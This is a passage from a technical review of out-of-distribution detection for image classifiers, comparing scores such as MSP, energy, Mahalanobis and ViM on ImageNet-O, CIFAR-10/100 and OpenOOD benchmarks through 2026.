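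Basart says the images "transfer" if a network the makers did not use for filtering does not do significantly better than the one they did use. By that strict definition, DeiT-base and Res2Net-152 are doubtful cases, because they detected more of the novel images than the ResNets did. Both were still far from usable as detectors.

Pretraining on ImageNet-21K raised the ResNet-50's AUPR by 5.7 points, less than changing the architecture could. Extra data did not always help. A ResNet-50 pretrained on Places365, a large collection of scenes, had an AUPR of 14.9%.

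Hendrycks and colleagues also tried three alternatives to MSP:

- The maximum logit was slightly worse on average across more than ten networks. It lowered the AUPR of one of them, DenseNet-121, from 16.1% to 15.8%, and raised that of a large ResNeXt from 20.5% to 20.6%.
- A confidence branch, an extra output that the network learns to use for rating its own predictions, gave 14.3%, about two points below MSP.
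- Rotation prediction, which trains the network to recognise how far an image has been turned, left the AUPR of ResNet-50 at 16.2%.

The filter probably contributed to the maximum logit's failure. An image with a very high softmax probability usually has a high top logit too, so choosing images that fooled MSP also tended to choose images that fool the maximum logit. The dataset's makers did not try outlier exposure, which trains a network on examples of novel images, because the method's inventors had not got it to work on ImageNet-1K at full image size. Basart points out that the 800 ImageNet-1K classes outside the test could supply such examples.

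### Logits and features compared

Later researchers kept the 2,000 images but changed the rest of the test. When Wang and colleagues introduced ViM, they used classifiers for all 1,000 classes, took the familiar images from the whole ImageNet-1K validation set, and reported AUROC and FPR95. Each table cell gives AUROC, then FPR95, both in per cent.

| Network | Training data | MSP | Energy | Mahalanobis | ViM |
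|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50d | ImageNet-1K | 56.1 / 93.9 | 54.0 / 90.1 | 80.2 / 76.0 | 81.0 / 74.8 |
| BiT | ImageNet-1K | 57.1 / 96.9 | 63.6 / 96.4 | 80.4 / 70.1 | 83.9 / 61.5 |
| DeiT | ImageNet-1K | 63.7 / 87.2 | 60.6 / 82.8 | 76.0 / 90.3 | 75.3 / 89.4 |
| Swin | ImageNet-21K, then 1K | 79.0 / 63.7 | 82.3 / 45.7 | 85.5 / 73.6 | 88.8 / 59.2 |
| ViT | ImageNet-21K, then 1K | 81.9 / 64.9 | 90.5 / 41.3 | 92.8 / 37.0 | 92.6 / 36.8 |

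ResNet-50d is an improved ResNet-50, BiT is a larger related network with 101 layers, and the other three are transformers. The original table lists an AUROC of 95.3% for ViM on DeiT, a misprint for 75.3%, which is the only value that fits the average in the same row.

On the three networks with only ImageNet-1K training, MSP and energy were not far above chance. The Mahalanobis score and ViM had AUROCs of 75% to 84% on the same networks, so the features contained evidence of novelty that MSP and energy did not capture. On ResNet-50d, ViM's residual alone had an AUROC of 81.2%, slightly better than ViM itself, so adding energy to the residual did not help. It did help on ViT, where the residual alone had an AUROC of 88.2%, energy 90.5%, and ViM 92.6%.

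The way the images were selected probably exaggerates the advantage of scores that use features. The filter chose novel images with high softmax probabilities, which puts every score that depends on the logits at a disadvantage, but it did not select directly against unusual features. On BiT, moving from MSP to ViM raised the AUROC by 26.8 points on ImageNet-O but by only 7.4 points on OpenImage-O, whose images were checked by hand and not filtered by confidence. Selection can't be the whole explanation, though, because the gain was 19.1 points on Textures, whose images weren't selected for high confidence either.

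Wang and colleagues also found that the choice of score mattered on ImageNet-O. With BiT, the best of their nine scores beat the average of the nine by 14.4 points, the widest gap on any of their four test sets. They took a wide gap as a sign that a specialised score can easily improve results on a test.

AUROC and FPR95 rank the scores differently on DeiT and Swin. On both networks, energy had a lower AUROC than the Mahalanobis score and ViM but a better (lower) FPR95. The difference in FPR95 was larger on Swin, where energy accepted 45.7% of the novel images and the Mahalanobis score accepted 73.6%.

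Confusion between similar training classes accounts for part of MSP's poor result. Wang and colleagues tried a version that adds up the probabilities within groups of related classes and then takes the largest total, so an image of a dog from a training class keeps a high score even when the network splits its probability among several breeds. On BiT, grouping raised the AUROC from 57.1% to 63.9%. On ViT, it raised the AUROC from 81.9% to 84.5% but worsened the FPR95 from 64.9% to 71.9%.

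### Scores below chance

None of the scores in the table had an AUROC below 50%, but Wang and colleagues did report one such case, 48.8% for ReAct on RepVGG, another convolutional network. ReAct caps unusually large feature values before computing the energy score. Liu, Lochman and Zach (2023) repeated most of these experiments in *GEN* and got 59.8% for the same combination, so the result was not stable.

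GradNorm fell more clearly below 50%, the AUROC expected from random guessing, on three networks. This score uses the size of a gradient, which measures how strongly a training loss would respond to small changes in the weights. Its AUROC on ImageNet-O was 47.8% on RepVGG, 40.9% on ResNet-50d and 33.1% on DeiT. The score still contained information on DeiT, because reversing its sign would have ranked 66.9% of pairs correctly, more than MSP did. But on ViT it had an AUROC of 80.4% with its usual sign, and an engineer without novel images to test on would not know when to reverse it.

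### Using more of the probabilities, and clipping the features

Liu, Lochman and Zach proposed a score of their own, also called GEN, which needs only the softmax probabilities. It resembles entropy, a measure of how widely the probability is spread:

S(x) = −Σₖ [pₖ(1 − pₖ)]^γ

The sum runs over the 100 largest probabilities, and γ is 0.1. Because this exponent is so small, even tiny probabilities add substantially to the sum. Suppose a familiar image and a novel one both have a top probability of 95%. The familiar image has its other 5% on a single similar class, while the novel image has it spread evenly over 99 classes. MSP is 0.95 for both, but GEN is −1.5 for the familiar image and −47.1 for the novel one.

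Averaged over six networks, GEN had an AUROC of 73.7% on ImageNet-O, compared with 66.6% for MSP and 69.0% for energy. So using all the probabilities gives more evidence than using only the largest, even on images selected to make the largest one misleading. At the usual threshold, however, energy did better than GEN, with an average FPR95 of 74.0% compared with 77.8%. The scores that use features still had higher AUROCs, at 81.9% for Mahalanobis and 83.1% for ViM.

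Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Boosting Out-of-distribution Detection with Typical Features*, changed the features before calculating the score. They argue that extreme feature values are rare during training, so a classifier handles them unreliably. Many networks contain batch normalisation layers, which store a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each feature. The method uses these to limit each feature to the range from μ − λσ to μ + λσ, where a smaller λ gives a narrower range. For a feature with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, a λ of 2 gives a range from 0 to 2, so a value of 5 becomes 2 and a value of 1.8 is unchanged.

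Clipping with a small λ makes the scores of familiar images vary less, but it also distorts the features and can erase real differences between familiar and novel images. On a ResNet-50, clipping raised the AUROC on ImageNet-O from 56.7% to 64.5%. With the energy score, clipping averaged 94.3% on four datasets that researchers usually treat as far from the training data, about 30 points higher than on ImageNet-O.

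### Results from 2026

*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 scores on each of eight networks. The table gives each network's best result on ImageNet-O, and its best AUROC on ImageNet-OOD for comparison. ImageNet-OOD also takes its images of new classes from ImageNet-21K, but its makers did not select them for fooling a network.

| Network | ImageNet-O FPR95 | ImageNet-O AUROC | ImageNet-OOD AUROC |
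|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 69.2% | 79.5% | 85.6% |
| SwinV2-B | 38.4% | 91.5% | 91.3% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 32.8% | 93.2% | 93.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 31.9% | 93.6% | 93.3% |
| DINOv2-g | 30.6% | 93.4% | 91.5% |
| DINOv3-7B | 30.6% | 92.6% | 90.0% |
| ConvNeXtV2-L | 22.7% | 94.7% | 94.5% |
| EVA02-L | 18.0% | 95.8% | 96.2% |

The best network was EVA02-L, a transformer with 305 million parameters. It was first trained to fill in hidden parts of images and then trained on the labels of ImageNet-21K and ImageNet-1K. Both of its ImageNet-O figures come from Mahalanobis++, which scales every feature vector to length one before computing the Mahalanobis score. All the figures in the table are somewhat optimistic, because Rozumnyi and colleagues picked the best of 21 scores after seeing the results on each test set, while an engineer has to choose one beforehand.

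Comparing results on ImageNet-O and ImageNet-OOD gives a rough idea of how much the original selection still matters. ResNet-50 did 6.1 points worse on ImageNet-O than on ImageNet-OOD. None of the other seven networks did more than 0.4 points worse, and DINOv3-7B did 2.6 points better. We would expect this if many ImageNet-O images are hard because of weaknesses that ResNet-50 and its contemporaries have but newer networks don't. The evidence is only suggestive, because ResNet-50 is also the only one of the eight networks without additional pretraining, and the two test sets contain different kinds of classes (ImageNet-OOD has no living things, for example).

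Some of EVA02-L's remaining errors come from images that show a training-class object, but removing those images doesn't bring its error rate close to zero. Its FPR95 with Mahalanobis++ was 12.3% on 309 images checked for NINCO and found free of such objects, compared with 18.0% on the full set. If about a fifth of the full set contains a training-class object, EVA02-L accepted only about 40% of the images in that fifth. It rejected the others perhaps because the familiar object was small or in the background.

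Rozumnyi and colleagues also tested eight vision-language models, which learn to match pictures with text and can classify an image by comparing it with the names of the classes. With the names of the 1,000 training classes alone, a score based on the best match had an average FPR95 of 60.8% on ImageNet-O. They then added a list of names for things outside those classes and used the score

S(x) = K / (K + N)

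where K is the image's total similarity to the training names and N is its total similarity to the added names. If K is 30, adding "Tyrannosaurus" and other names with a combined similarity of 70 lowers the score from 1 to 0.3. The best list combined words from WordNet with close relatives of each training class suggested by a language model, and it brought the average FPR95 down to 47.6%. With the true names of the classes in ImageNet-O, the figure was 19.0%. Nobody would have those names in a real application, but the result means that the models can distinguish most of the images once they have the right words to compare them with.

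### Score, backbone, pretraining and measure

The early AUPR of 16.2% and the 2026 AUROC of 95.8% can't be compared directly because they are different measures. DeiT-base with MSP had an AUPR of 24.8% in the original test and an AUROC of 63.7% in the test by Wang and colleagues. Both tests used the same score and network design, so most of the 39-point difference comes from the measure, though some may come from the increase from 200 familiar classes to 1,000.

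In the results of Wang and colleagues, changing the score helped about as much as changing the network. ResNet-50d with MSP had an AUROC of 56.1%. Switching the score to ViM added 24.9 points, and switching the network to ViT instead added 25.7. Making both changes added 36.4 points, so ViM added only 10.7 points once ViT was in place. The better network and the better score therefore partly correct the same mistakes.

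Changing the backbone usually changes both the architecture and the pretraining data. DeiT and ViT help separate the two effects because both are transformers of the same basic size, with patches of 16 by 16 pixels. Going from ResNet-50d to DeiT, which changes the architecture but keeps ImageNet-1K as the training data, raised the AUROC of MSP by 7.5 points but lowered that of ViM by 5.7. Going from DeiT to ViT, which adds pretraining on ImageNet-21K (the collection that contains the ImageNet-O images), raised MSP by 18.2 points, energy by 29.9 and ViM by 17.3. Pretraining is therefore the more likely source of most of the improvement. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, since DeiT's training altered and mixed images more aggressively, and ViT used images 384 pixels wide instead of 224.

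New scores have added little on this test since 2022. On ViT-B/16, the best of nine scores tested by Wang and colleagues in 2022 had an AUROC of 92.8%, and the best of 21 tested by Rozumnyi and colleagues in 2026 had 93.6%. The lowest FPR95 fell from 36.8% to 31.9%. These figures may overstate the progress, because Rozumnyi and colleagues removed mislabelled and ambiguous images from the familiar set, which can make detection look easier. Replacing ViT-B/16 with EVA02-L in the 2026 test lowered the FPR95 by another 13.9 points, to 18.0%. Both networks were trained on ImageNet-21K labels, so this improvement must have come from something else, such as EVA02-L's larger size, additional pretraining without labels or higher image resolution.

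## Fine-tuning experiments with pretrained transformers on CIFAR classes

On ImageNet-O, pretraining seemed to account for most of the improvement, but the networks in that comparison also differed in other ways. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are small enough for researchers to fine-tune several pretrained networks on the same training classes and compare them directly.

CIFAR-100 has 100 classes, which include mammals, fish, flowers, household devices and vehicles. CIFAR-10 has ten: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. In the more common version of the test, a network learns the CIFAR-100 classes and has to reject CIFAR-10 images. The reverse version swaps the two datasets. The images are only 32 pixels wide, and each dataset has 10,000 test images.

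Detecting CIFAR-10 images with a classifier trained on CIFAR-100 is harder than the reverse. Ren and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet, a convolutional network, from scratch on each dataset. MSP had an AUROC of 80.1% when CIFAR-10 was novel and 89.3% when CIFAR-100 was novel. There are three likely reasons for the gap. With 100 training classes instead of 10, a novel image has more chances to resemble one of them. Both datasets have 50,000 training images, so the CIFAR-100 classifier is trained on only 500 per class instead of 5,000. Its predictions on familiar images are also less confident, which lowers their scores.

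Overlapping classes also matter more when CIFAR-10 supplies the novel images. Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021), in *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, point out that many "automobile" images in CIFAR-10 show vans, which CIFAR-100 includes under "bus", and that "truck" overlaps with "pickup truck". Automobiles and trucks make up 2,000 of the 10,000 novel images in this direction, while buses and pickup trucks make up only 200 in the reverse direction. Some CIFAR-10 images are mislabelled and belong to CIFAR-100 classes, such as a fox labelled as a cat and a tractor labelled as a truck.

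Fort and colleagues also tried the task themselves, sorting 3,780 images by whether they belonged to one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, and got an AUROC of 95.9%. They gave only yes-or-no answers, so this figure is the average of their success rates on the two datasets. Graded answers might have raised it.

### The first large gain

Before 2021, the best AUROC in the harder direction was about 85%. Fort and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, on CIFAR-100. It had been pretrained on ImageNet-21K, whose labels include things like cats and trucks. After fine-tuning, the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 95.5%, and even MSP reached 91.9%. Fort and colleagues also fine-tuned other pretrained networks in the same way. The table gives AUROC in per cent.

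| Pretrained network | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 novel: Mahalanobis | CIFAR-10 novel: MSP | CIFAR-100 novel: Mahalanobis | CIFAR-100 novel: MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiT ResNet-50 | 87.0 | 81.7 | 81.2 | 95.5 | 85.9 |
| BiT ResNet-101, triple width | 91.6 | 90.1 | 83.7 | 94.6 | 85.3 |
| MLP-Mixer-B/16 | 90.4 | 95.3 | 90.2 | 97.9 | 96.3 |
| ViT-B/16 | 91.0 | 95.5 | 91.9 | 98.4 | 97.7 |
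| ResNet-50 + ViT-B/16 | 91.7 | 96.2 | 92.1 | 98.5 | 97.8 |

All five networks were pretrained on ImageNet-21K, but that pretraining is not enough by itself for good detection. With MSP, the BiT ResNet-50 did only one point better than the Wide ResNet that Ren and colleagues trained from scratch. Higher classification accuracy doesn't explain the differences either. The larger BiT was slightly more accurate than ViT-B/16 on CIFAR-100, but its AUROC with the Mahalanobis score was 5.4 points lower.

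The transformer's attention mechanism, which lets each patch of an image use information from the others, is not essential. MLP-Mixer also divides the image into patches but has no attention, and it came within 0.2 points of ViT-B/16 with the Mahalanobis score. Fort and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that pretraining helps ViT and MLP-Mixer more than it helps BiT. But they didn't train these networks on CIFAR-100 without pretraining, so the comparison can't separate the effects of pretraining and architecture.

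Even with a high AUROC, the scores made many errors at a fixed threshold. Fort and colleagues treat novel images as positives, so their FPR95 is the share of familiar images wrongly rejected when 95% of novel images are detected. For the combined ResNet-50 and ViT, it was 18.7% with the Mahalanobis score and 37.7% with MSP. With the same network, the Mahalanobis score did worse on the scenes of Places365, wrongly rejecting 29.2% of familiar images. This may be because CIFAR-100 also has scene classes, such as forest and sea.

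### The effect of labels in pretraining

The ImageNet-21K pretraining used labels. To find out how much the labels mattered, Fort and colleagues fine-tuned a ViT-B/16 pretrained with DINO, which learns from images without labels. This model was less accurate on CIFAR-100, so they also stopped fine-tuning a label-pretrained ViT early, at about the same accuracy.

| ViT-B/16 | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 | Mahalanobis AUROC | MSP AUROC |
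|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained without labels (DINO) | 89.0% | 88.8% | 81.3% |
| Pretrained with labels, stopped early | 88.7% | 93.1% | 88.8% |
| Pretrained with labels, fully fine-tuned | 91.0% | 95.5% | 91.9% |

At equal accuracy, the network pretrained with labels did better than the DINO network, by 4.3 points with the Mahalanobis score and 7.6 points with MSP. The two kinds of pretraining differ in more than the labels, so labels may not explain the whole gap. The DINO network still beat the label-pretrained BiT ResNet-50 by 7.1 points with the Mahalanobis score and matched it with MSP. The DINO features therefore contained information about novelty that the classifier's probabilities didn't reflect.

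### Pretrained features before and after fine-tuning

Ren and colleagues tested whether the fine-tuning is necessary. They took features from three pretrained networks and computed the Mahalanobis score and their relative Mahalanobis score, which subtracts the distance to a background Gaussian. They then fine-tuned two of the networks and repeated the test. They didn't fine-tune the third, CLIP, because it needs pairs of images and text for training. The table gives AUROC in per cent.

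| Network | Adapted to the training classes? | CIFAR-10 novel: Mahalanobis | CIFAR-10 novel: relative | CIFAR-100 novel: Mahalanobis | CIFAR-100 novel: relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet | Trained from scratch | 74.9 | 81.0 | 88.5 | 89.7 |
| ViT-B/16 | No | 67.2 | 79.9 | 84.9 | 89.7 |
| ViT-B/16 | Fine-tuned | 94.4 | 93.1 | 99.9 | 98.8 |
| BiT ResNet-50 | No | 81.4 | 84.6 | 86.7 | 89.9 |
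| BiT ResNet-50 | Fine-tuned | 81.4 | 84.6 | 94.6 | 94.9 |
| CLIP | No | 71.4 | 81.8 | 83.6 | 91.2 |

In the harder direction, ViT's pretrained features did no better than those of the Wide ResNet trained from scratch, and they did worse with the plain Mahalanobis score. Fine-tuning ViT raised that score's AUROC by 27 points, so the large gain came from pretraining and fine-tuning together.

The relative score helped most when the models had not been fine-tuned on the training classes, adding 12.7 points on ViT and 10.4 on CLIP. After fine-tuning, it lowered ViT's result by 1.3 points. Ren and colleagues suggest that pretrained features describe many aspects of an image that don't distinguish the training classes, and that fine-tuning removes most of this information. Subtracting the background distance then corrects little and may remove useful evidence.

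For BiT, the figures with CIFAR-10 as the novel set are identical before and after fine-tuning, although those with CIFAR-100 as the novel set changed by up to eight points. This looks like a copying error. The fine-tuned value of 81.4% is close to the 81.7% that Fort and colleagues got for the same network, so the error is probably in the figures from before fine-tuning. If so, the relative score's 3.2-point gain applies only to the fine-tuned BiT, and the result before fine-tuning is unknown.

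Ren and colleagues also tried the distance to the background Gaussian alone, which doesn't use class labels. In the harder direction, its AUROC was only 52.9%, close to guessing. The method doesn't require Gaussians. When they used a more flexible density model instead on the Wide ResNet, subtracting the background raised the AUROC from 76.1% to 78.3%, still below the 81.0% of the Gaussian version.

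### A replication with unstable results

Fort and colleagues did not say how many times they fine-tuned each network. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022), Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues repeated the ViT-B/16 experiment five times.

| Novel set | Score | Published AUROC | Mean of five runs | Standard deviation | Best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Mahalanobis | 95.5% | 91.1% | 7.9 | 95.2% |
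| CIFAR-10 | MSP | 91.9% | 89.0% | 5.0 | 92.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | Mahalanobis | 98.4% | 98.0% | 0.3 | 98.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | MSP | 97.7% | 96.7% | 0.4 | 97.7% |

The easier direction replicated well. In the harder direction, the published figure matched the best run, but the mean was 4.4 points lower. The large standard deviation probably comes from one bad run. If 95.2% was the highest of the five results, at least one must have been below 78%, while the other four could all have been around 95%. A result below 78% is worse than MSP on a Wide ResNet without pretraining.

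In the replication, the gain over the earlier best of 85% falls from 10.5 points to about 6, and the results vary so much that the mean of the five runs is uncertain by several points. The earlier best is also an uncertain baseline, because Jaeger and colleagues couldn't reproduce it with its original code. The replicated mean is still ten points higher than the 81.0% that Ren and colleagues got from a Wide ResNet with the relative score. Fine-tuned transformers can reach about 95%, and a separate result of 94.4% by Ren and colleagues suggests that this is not rare, but someone who fine-tunes only one network can't count on it.

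Smaller differences are less certain. The Mahalanobis score beat MSP by 3.6 points in the original test and 2.1 in the replication, and results for pretraining with and without labels differed by 4.3 points. All three differences are small compared with a standard deviation of 7.9.

Jaeger and colleagues also found a numerical problem with MSP. Fine-tuned transformers are often so confident that 32-bit arithmetic rounds their top probability to exactly 1, and MSP can't rank images that share the same score. Rounding affected 82% of their CIFAR-10 transformer's predictions. Switching to 64-bit arithmetic raised MSP's AUROC for finding misclassified CIFAR-10 images from 85.9% to 94.9%. On CIFAR-100 the gain was only 0.2 points, so rounding probably doesn't explain MSP's weaker results in the harder direction. Rounding could still understate MSP's performance in other tests of confident transformers.

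### A few known examples, or only the names

Fort and colleagues then gave the detector a few labelled examples of the novel classes. They trained a new output layer on the transformer's features to distinguish 110 classes, the 100 familiar ones and the ten novel ones, and used the total probability of the familiar classes as the score. The AUROC rose from 96.2% to 98.7% with one example per novel class, 99.5% with ten, and 99.7% with 100. Fine-tuning mattered here too, since one example per class gave only 88.7% on features that were not fine-tuned.

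These results also mean that overlapping classes limit detection less than the examples of vans and pickup trucks suggest. A detector that has learned the boundary between the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 classes can separate nearly all the images.

In most applications, however, nobody knows what the novel classes will be. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, measured how well this kind of training carries over to novel images from another source. They trained six architectures on CIFAR-100 and fitted a linear rule to separate the features of familiar and novel images. The rule had an average AUROC of 94.5% on new images from the novel dataset used for fitting, but only 74.7% when it was fitted on other novel datasets. A score that used no novel images at all reached 80.8%, so the fitted rule had mostly learned to recognise particular datasets. Lee and Kang used different networks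 and many more novel images than Fort and colleagues, so the size of the drop may not apply to the fine-tuned transformer. But the 98.7% is best understood as the result of recognising ten known classes, and is weak evidence of how well the detector would handle other novel classes.

The names of the novel classes can help detection almost as much as images of them. Fort and colleagues used CLIP without fine-tuning and scored images by class names, as later tests of vision-language models on ImageNet-O did. The AUROC was 69.5% with only the CIFAR-100 names and 94.7% with the ten CIFAR-10 names added. Adding "the opposite of" each CIFAR-100 name instead, which requires no knowledge of the novel classes, gave only 61.4%.

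### Deliberate changes to the pixels

The high scores on this test apply to ordinary photographs. *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (Fort, 2022) tested detectors on novel images deliberately altered so that the detector would accept them. No pixel value changed by more than 1/255 of its full range. The first three scores in the table use ViT-L/16, a larger transformer fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, and CLIP uses the names of both sets of classes.

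| Score | AUROC before the changes | AUROC after the changes |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 94.3% | 27.5% |
| Mahalanobis | 98.0% | 41.3% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 97.1% | 71.8% |
| CLIP with both lists of names | 94.7% | Below 10% |

Only the relative score stayed above chance, although it was slightly worse than the plain Mahalanobis score on unaltered images. Fort altered only 128 CIFAR-10 images, but drops of 25 to more than 80 points are too large to be explained by the small sample. The detectors work as well as before on unaltered images, but a high AUROC on CIFAR is no evidence that they are secure against someone who alters an image to get it accepted.

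### Where the results stand in 2026

The highest of the recent results comes from *ScientistTwo* (2026), a project on AI that does research autonomously. It used a ViT pretrained on ImageNet-21K and combined a form of the relative Mahalanobis score with the energy score and a residual similar to ViM's. With CIFAR-10 as the novel set, the combination had an AUROC of 97.5% and an FPR95 of 12.6%. X-Maha, an earlier variant of the Mahalanobis score, had an AUROC of 95.9% and an FPR95 of 22.3% on the same features, so the gain comes from the score. The improvement in AUROC is small, but the relative reduction in FPR95 is more than 40%.

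Fine-tuning is no longer necessary to reach an AUROC in the mid-90s. In *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026) used features from DINOv3-L, a large transformer pretrained without labels, without changing its weights. They trained a small second network to remove noise from the features of CIFAR-100 images, again without class labels. Their score measures whether that network responds to a new image's features as it does to those of familiar images. The score reached an AUROC of 94.3% in the harder direction. In 2021, Ren and colleagues reached at most 84.6% from pretrained features without fine-tuning, even with class labels. The two studies used different backbones and different scores, so comparing them doesn't show which change helped more. Across nine image tests, though,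 Barkley and colleagues found that the gap between their score and a simple Mahalanobis distance without labels nearly disappeared as the backbone improved.

Methods without features from large-scale pretraining are still far behind. *Attraction-Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports an AUROC of 78.5% for MSP in the harder direction, using the standard CIFAR-100 networks of OpenOOD v1.5, which have no such pretraining. MSP scored between 76.1% and 79.2% on the four far test sets, so the near classes were no harder for these small networks than the far ones.

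Better scores help such networks only moderately. In *MahaVar*, Kim and Yoon (2026) tested a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100 against six novel datasets, including CIFAR-10. The average AUROC was 78.7% for MSP, 66.9% for the Mahalanobis score and 82.8% for Mahalanobis++. Their own score also uses how much an image's distances to the class means vary, because a familiar image tends to be close to one mean and far from the others. It reached 83.8%, the best of the 17 scores compared but well below what MSP achieves on a fine-tuned transformer.

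Pretraining on other kinds of data does not guarantee a good result either. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) improves the choice of the extra texts that CLIP compares with each image. It reports an AUROC of 84.2% with CIFAR-10 as the novel set and 91.8% in the reverse direction. Knowing the true names of the novel classes, as Fort and colleagues did, still adds about ten points in the harder direction. *DUO* (2026) takes its score from a diffusion model, a type of image generator, and reports 65.7% and 87.6% for the same two directions. This 22-point gap is much larger than the gap for fine-tuned transformers.

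In *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022), Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues argued that the CIFAR test had little room left for progress after Fort and colleagues reached 96%. They used an image generator to make pictures that look like the training images but belong to none of the classes, and found that fine-tuned vision transformers did consistently worse on these than on the usual test sets. Generated pictures may be hard for reasons that don't apply to photographs of real new classes. But the objection to the CIFAR test has become stronger since then, at least for pretrained networks, because the best AUROC is now above the 95.9% that people achieved and some of the remaining errors are foxes labelled as cats.

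## Scores compared on the same ImageNet classifiers

Researchers can compare scores directly by applying them to the same images and the same trained classifier, without changing its weights. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) compares scores this way. For ImageNet-1K, its familiar images are 45,000 photographs from the validation set. The near and far results are averages over the test sets in each group. NINCO therefore counts as much in the near result as SSB-hard, which has 49,000 images and is about eight times as large.

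Zhang and colleagues grouped these test sets by how well existing scores did on them and called the harder sets near, because they found it hard to say which new classes were close in meaning to the 1,000 varied training classes. Lower results on the near group therefore come partly from how the groups were defined. The grouping doesn't determine which scores do best on each group, though, or how far they improve on MSP.

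The most recent large comparison on this benchmark is by Shin and Kim, who ran 18 scores on seven networks before adding their own subspace measure to each. According to their appendix, every network is a public checkpoint labelled IMAGENET1K_V1 from torchvision, a library of image models. They did not fine-tune any of them. The ViT-B/16 among them had no extra pretraining, unlike the ViT-B/16 networks that did well on ImageNet-O and CIFAR. Torchvision's developers trained it from scratch with a recipe adapted from DeiT's, according to PyTorch's documentation page *vit_b_16*. They also offer a ViT-B/16 labelled IMAGENET1K_SWAG_E2E_V1, which they fine-tuned from an earlier set of weights, so "IMAGENET1K" in a label doesn't rule out extra pretraining. Zhang and colleagues used torchvision's ResNet-50 and Swin-T, a small transformer, and describe both as trained on ImageNet-1K.

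### Results on three classifiers

The table gives Shin and Kim's results for each score without their added measure. Each cell has the near AUROC, then the far AUROC, in per cent.

| Score | ViT-B/16 | ResNet-50 | Swin-T |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 73.5 / 86.0 | 76.0 / 85.2 | 76.8 / 86.3 |
| Maximum logit | 68.3 / 83.5 | 76.5 / 89.6 | 75.7 / 84.8 |
| Energy | 62.4 / 79.0 | 75.9 / 89.5 | 73.2 / 81.3 |
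| GEN | 76.3 / 91.4 | 76.9 / 89.8 | 79.0 / 91.0 |
| KNN | 73.9 / 90.7 | 68.6 / 90.3 | 71.4 / 89.2 |
| Mahalanobis | 79.0 / 92.7 | 55.4 / 74.1 | 75.2 / 91.5 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 80.0 / 92.6 | 76.7 / 86.2 | 78.2 / 92.3 |
| Mahalanobis++ | 79.9 / 93.3 | 74.7 / 95.1 | 78.9 / 93.7 |
| Relative Mahalanobis++ | 80.1 / 92.6 | 75.8 / 85.2 | 79.7 / 92.4 |
| ViM | 77.0 / 92.9 | 72.0 / 92.6 | 75.3 / 93.3 |
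| ReAct | 69.3 / 85.7 | 77.4 / 93.7 | 75.6 / 88.2 |
| ASH | 53.2 / 51.6 | 78.2 / 95.7 | 46.5 / 44.6 |

Relative Mahalanobis++ scales the features to length one and then subtracts the background distance.

The ranking changes a lot with the classifier. For near classes, the Mahalanobis score is among the best on the ViT, at 79.0%, but the worst of all 18 on ResNet-50, at 55.4%. Energy is level with MSP on ResNet-50 but 11 points behind it on the ViT. A score chosen from the ResNet-50 results could easily do worse than MSP on a ViT.

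On ResNet-50, scaling the features to length one raises the Mahalanobis score's near AUROC from 55.4% to 74.7%, and subtracting the background distance instead raises it to 76.7%. Doing both gives 75.8%, so the two corrections seem to fix much the same problem. On the ViT, where the plain score already works, each correction adds only about one percentage point.

Energy's weakness on the ViT fits the results on ImageNet-O, where energy also had a lower AUROC than MSP on DeiT, whose training recipe was used for this ViT. Energy did not trail MSP there on a ViT with extra pretraining.

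Every score in the table detects far classes much better than near classes, except ASH on the two transformers. The best result on far classes is above 93% on all three classifiers, while the best on near classes is between 78% and 80%. Better scores also help much less on near classes. On ResNet-50, replacing MSP with ASH reduces the share of wrongly ranked pairs by about 70% on far classes (from 14.8% to 4.3%), but by only 9% on near classes (from 24.0% to 21.8%).

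Some scores detect far classes better than MSP but near classes worse. On ResNet-50, Mahalanobis++ is 9.9 points ahead of MSP on far classes and 1.3 points behind on near classes. ViM is 7.4 points ahead and 4.0 behind, and KNN is 5.1 ahead and 7.5 behind.

Zhang and colleagues also found that progress on near classes has been slower, and they suggest that researchers have mostly designed and tested their scores on far images. The benchmark may add to the imbalance through the way it tunes scores that have settings, such as k in KNN. It can pick the values that work best on a set of validation images, and for ImageNet the novel images in that set come from OpenImage-O, which is in the far group. Those values may not be the best ones for near images.

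Different settings may also explain why a score's results can differ between papers. Zhang and colleagues report a near AUROC of 71.1% for KNN on ResNet-50, compared with 68.6% in the table, although their results for MSP, ViM, ASH and relative Mahalanobis are within 0.3 points of the table's. The 2.5-point difference for KNN is larger than ASH's advantage over MSP on near classes.

Every score still made many errors on near classes, with an FPR95 of at least 63% on all three classifiers. Shin and Kim built on OpenOOD's code, which treats novel images as positives, so their FPR95 should be the share of familiar images wrongly rejected when the threshold is set to catch 95% of novel ones.

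### Why ASH fails on transformers

ASH, short for activation shaping, changes the features before calculating the energy score. Xu and colleagues describe the steps. For each image, ASH sets all features up to a chosen percentile to zero and multiplies the rest by exp(r), where

r = sum of all features / sum of the features that remain

If the features are (1, 2, 3, 4) and the cut is at the halfway point, the 1 and the 2 become zero. Here r is 10 / 7 = 1.43, so the 3 and the 4 grow by a factor of exp(1.43), or about 4.2.

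Xu and colleagues found that the improvement comes from the multiplication, and that setting the small features to zero makes detection worse when done alone. In familiar images, the largest features tend to make up a smaller share of the total than in unfamiliar ones, so r is larger and raises the energy score more.

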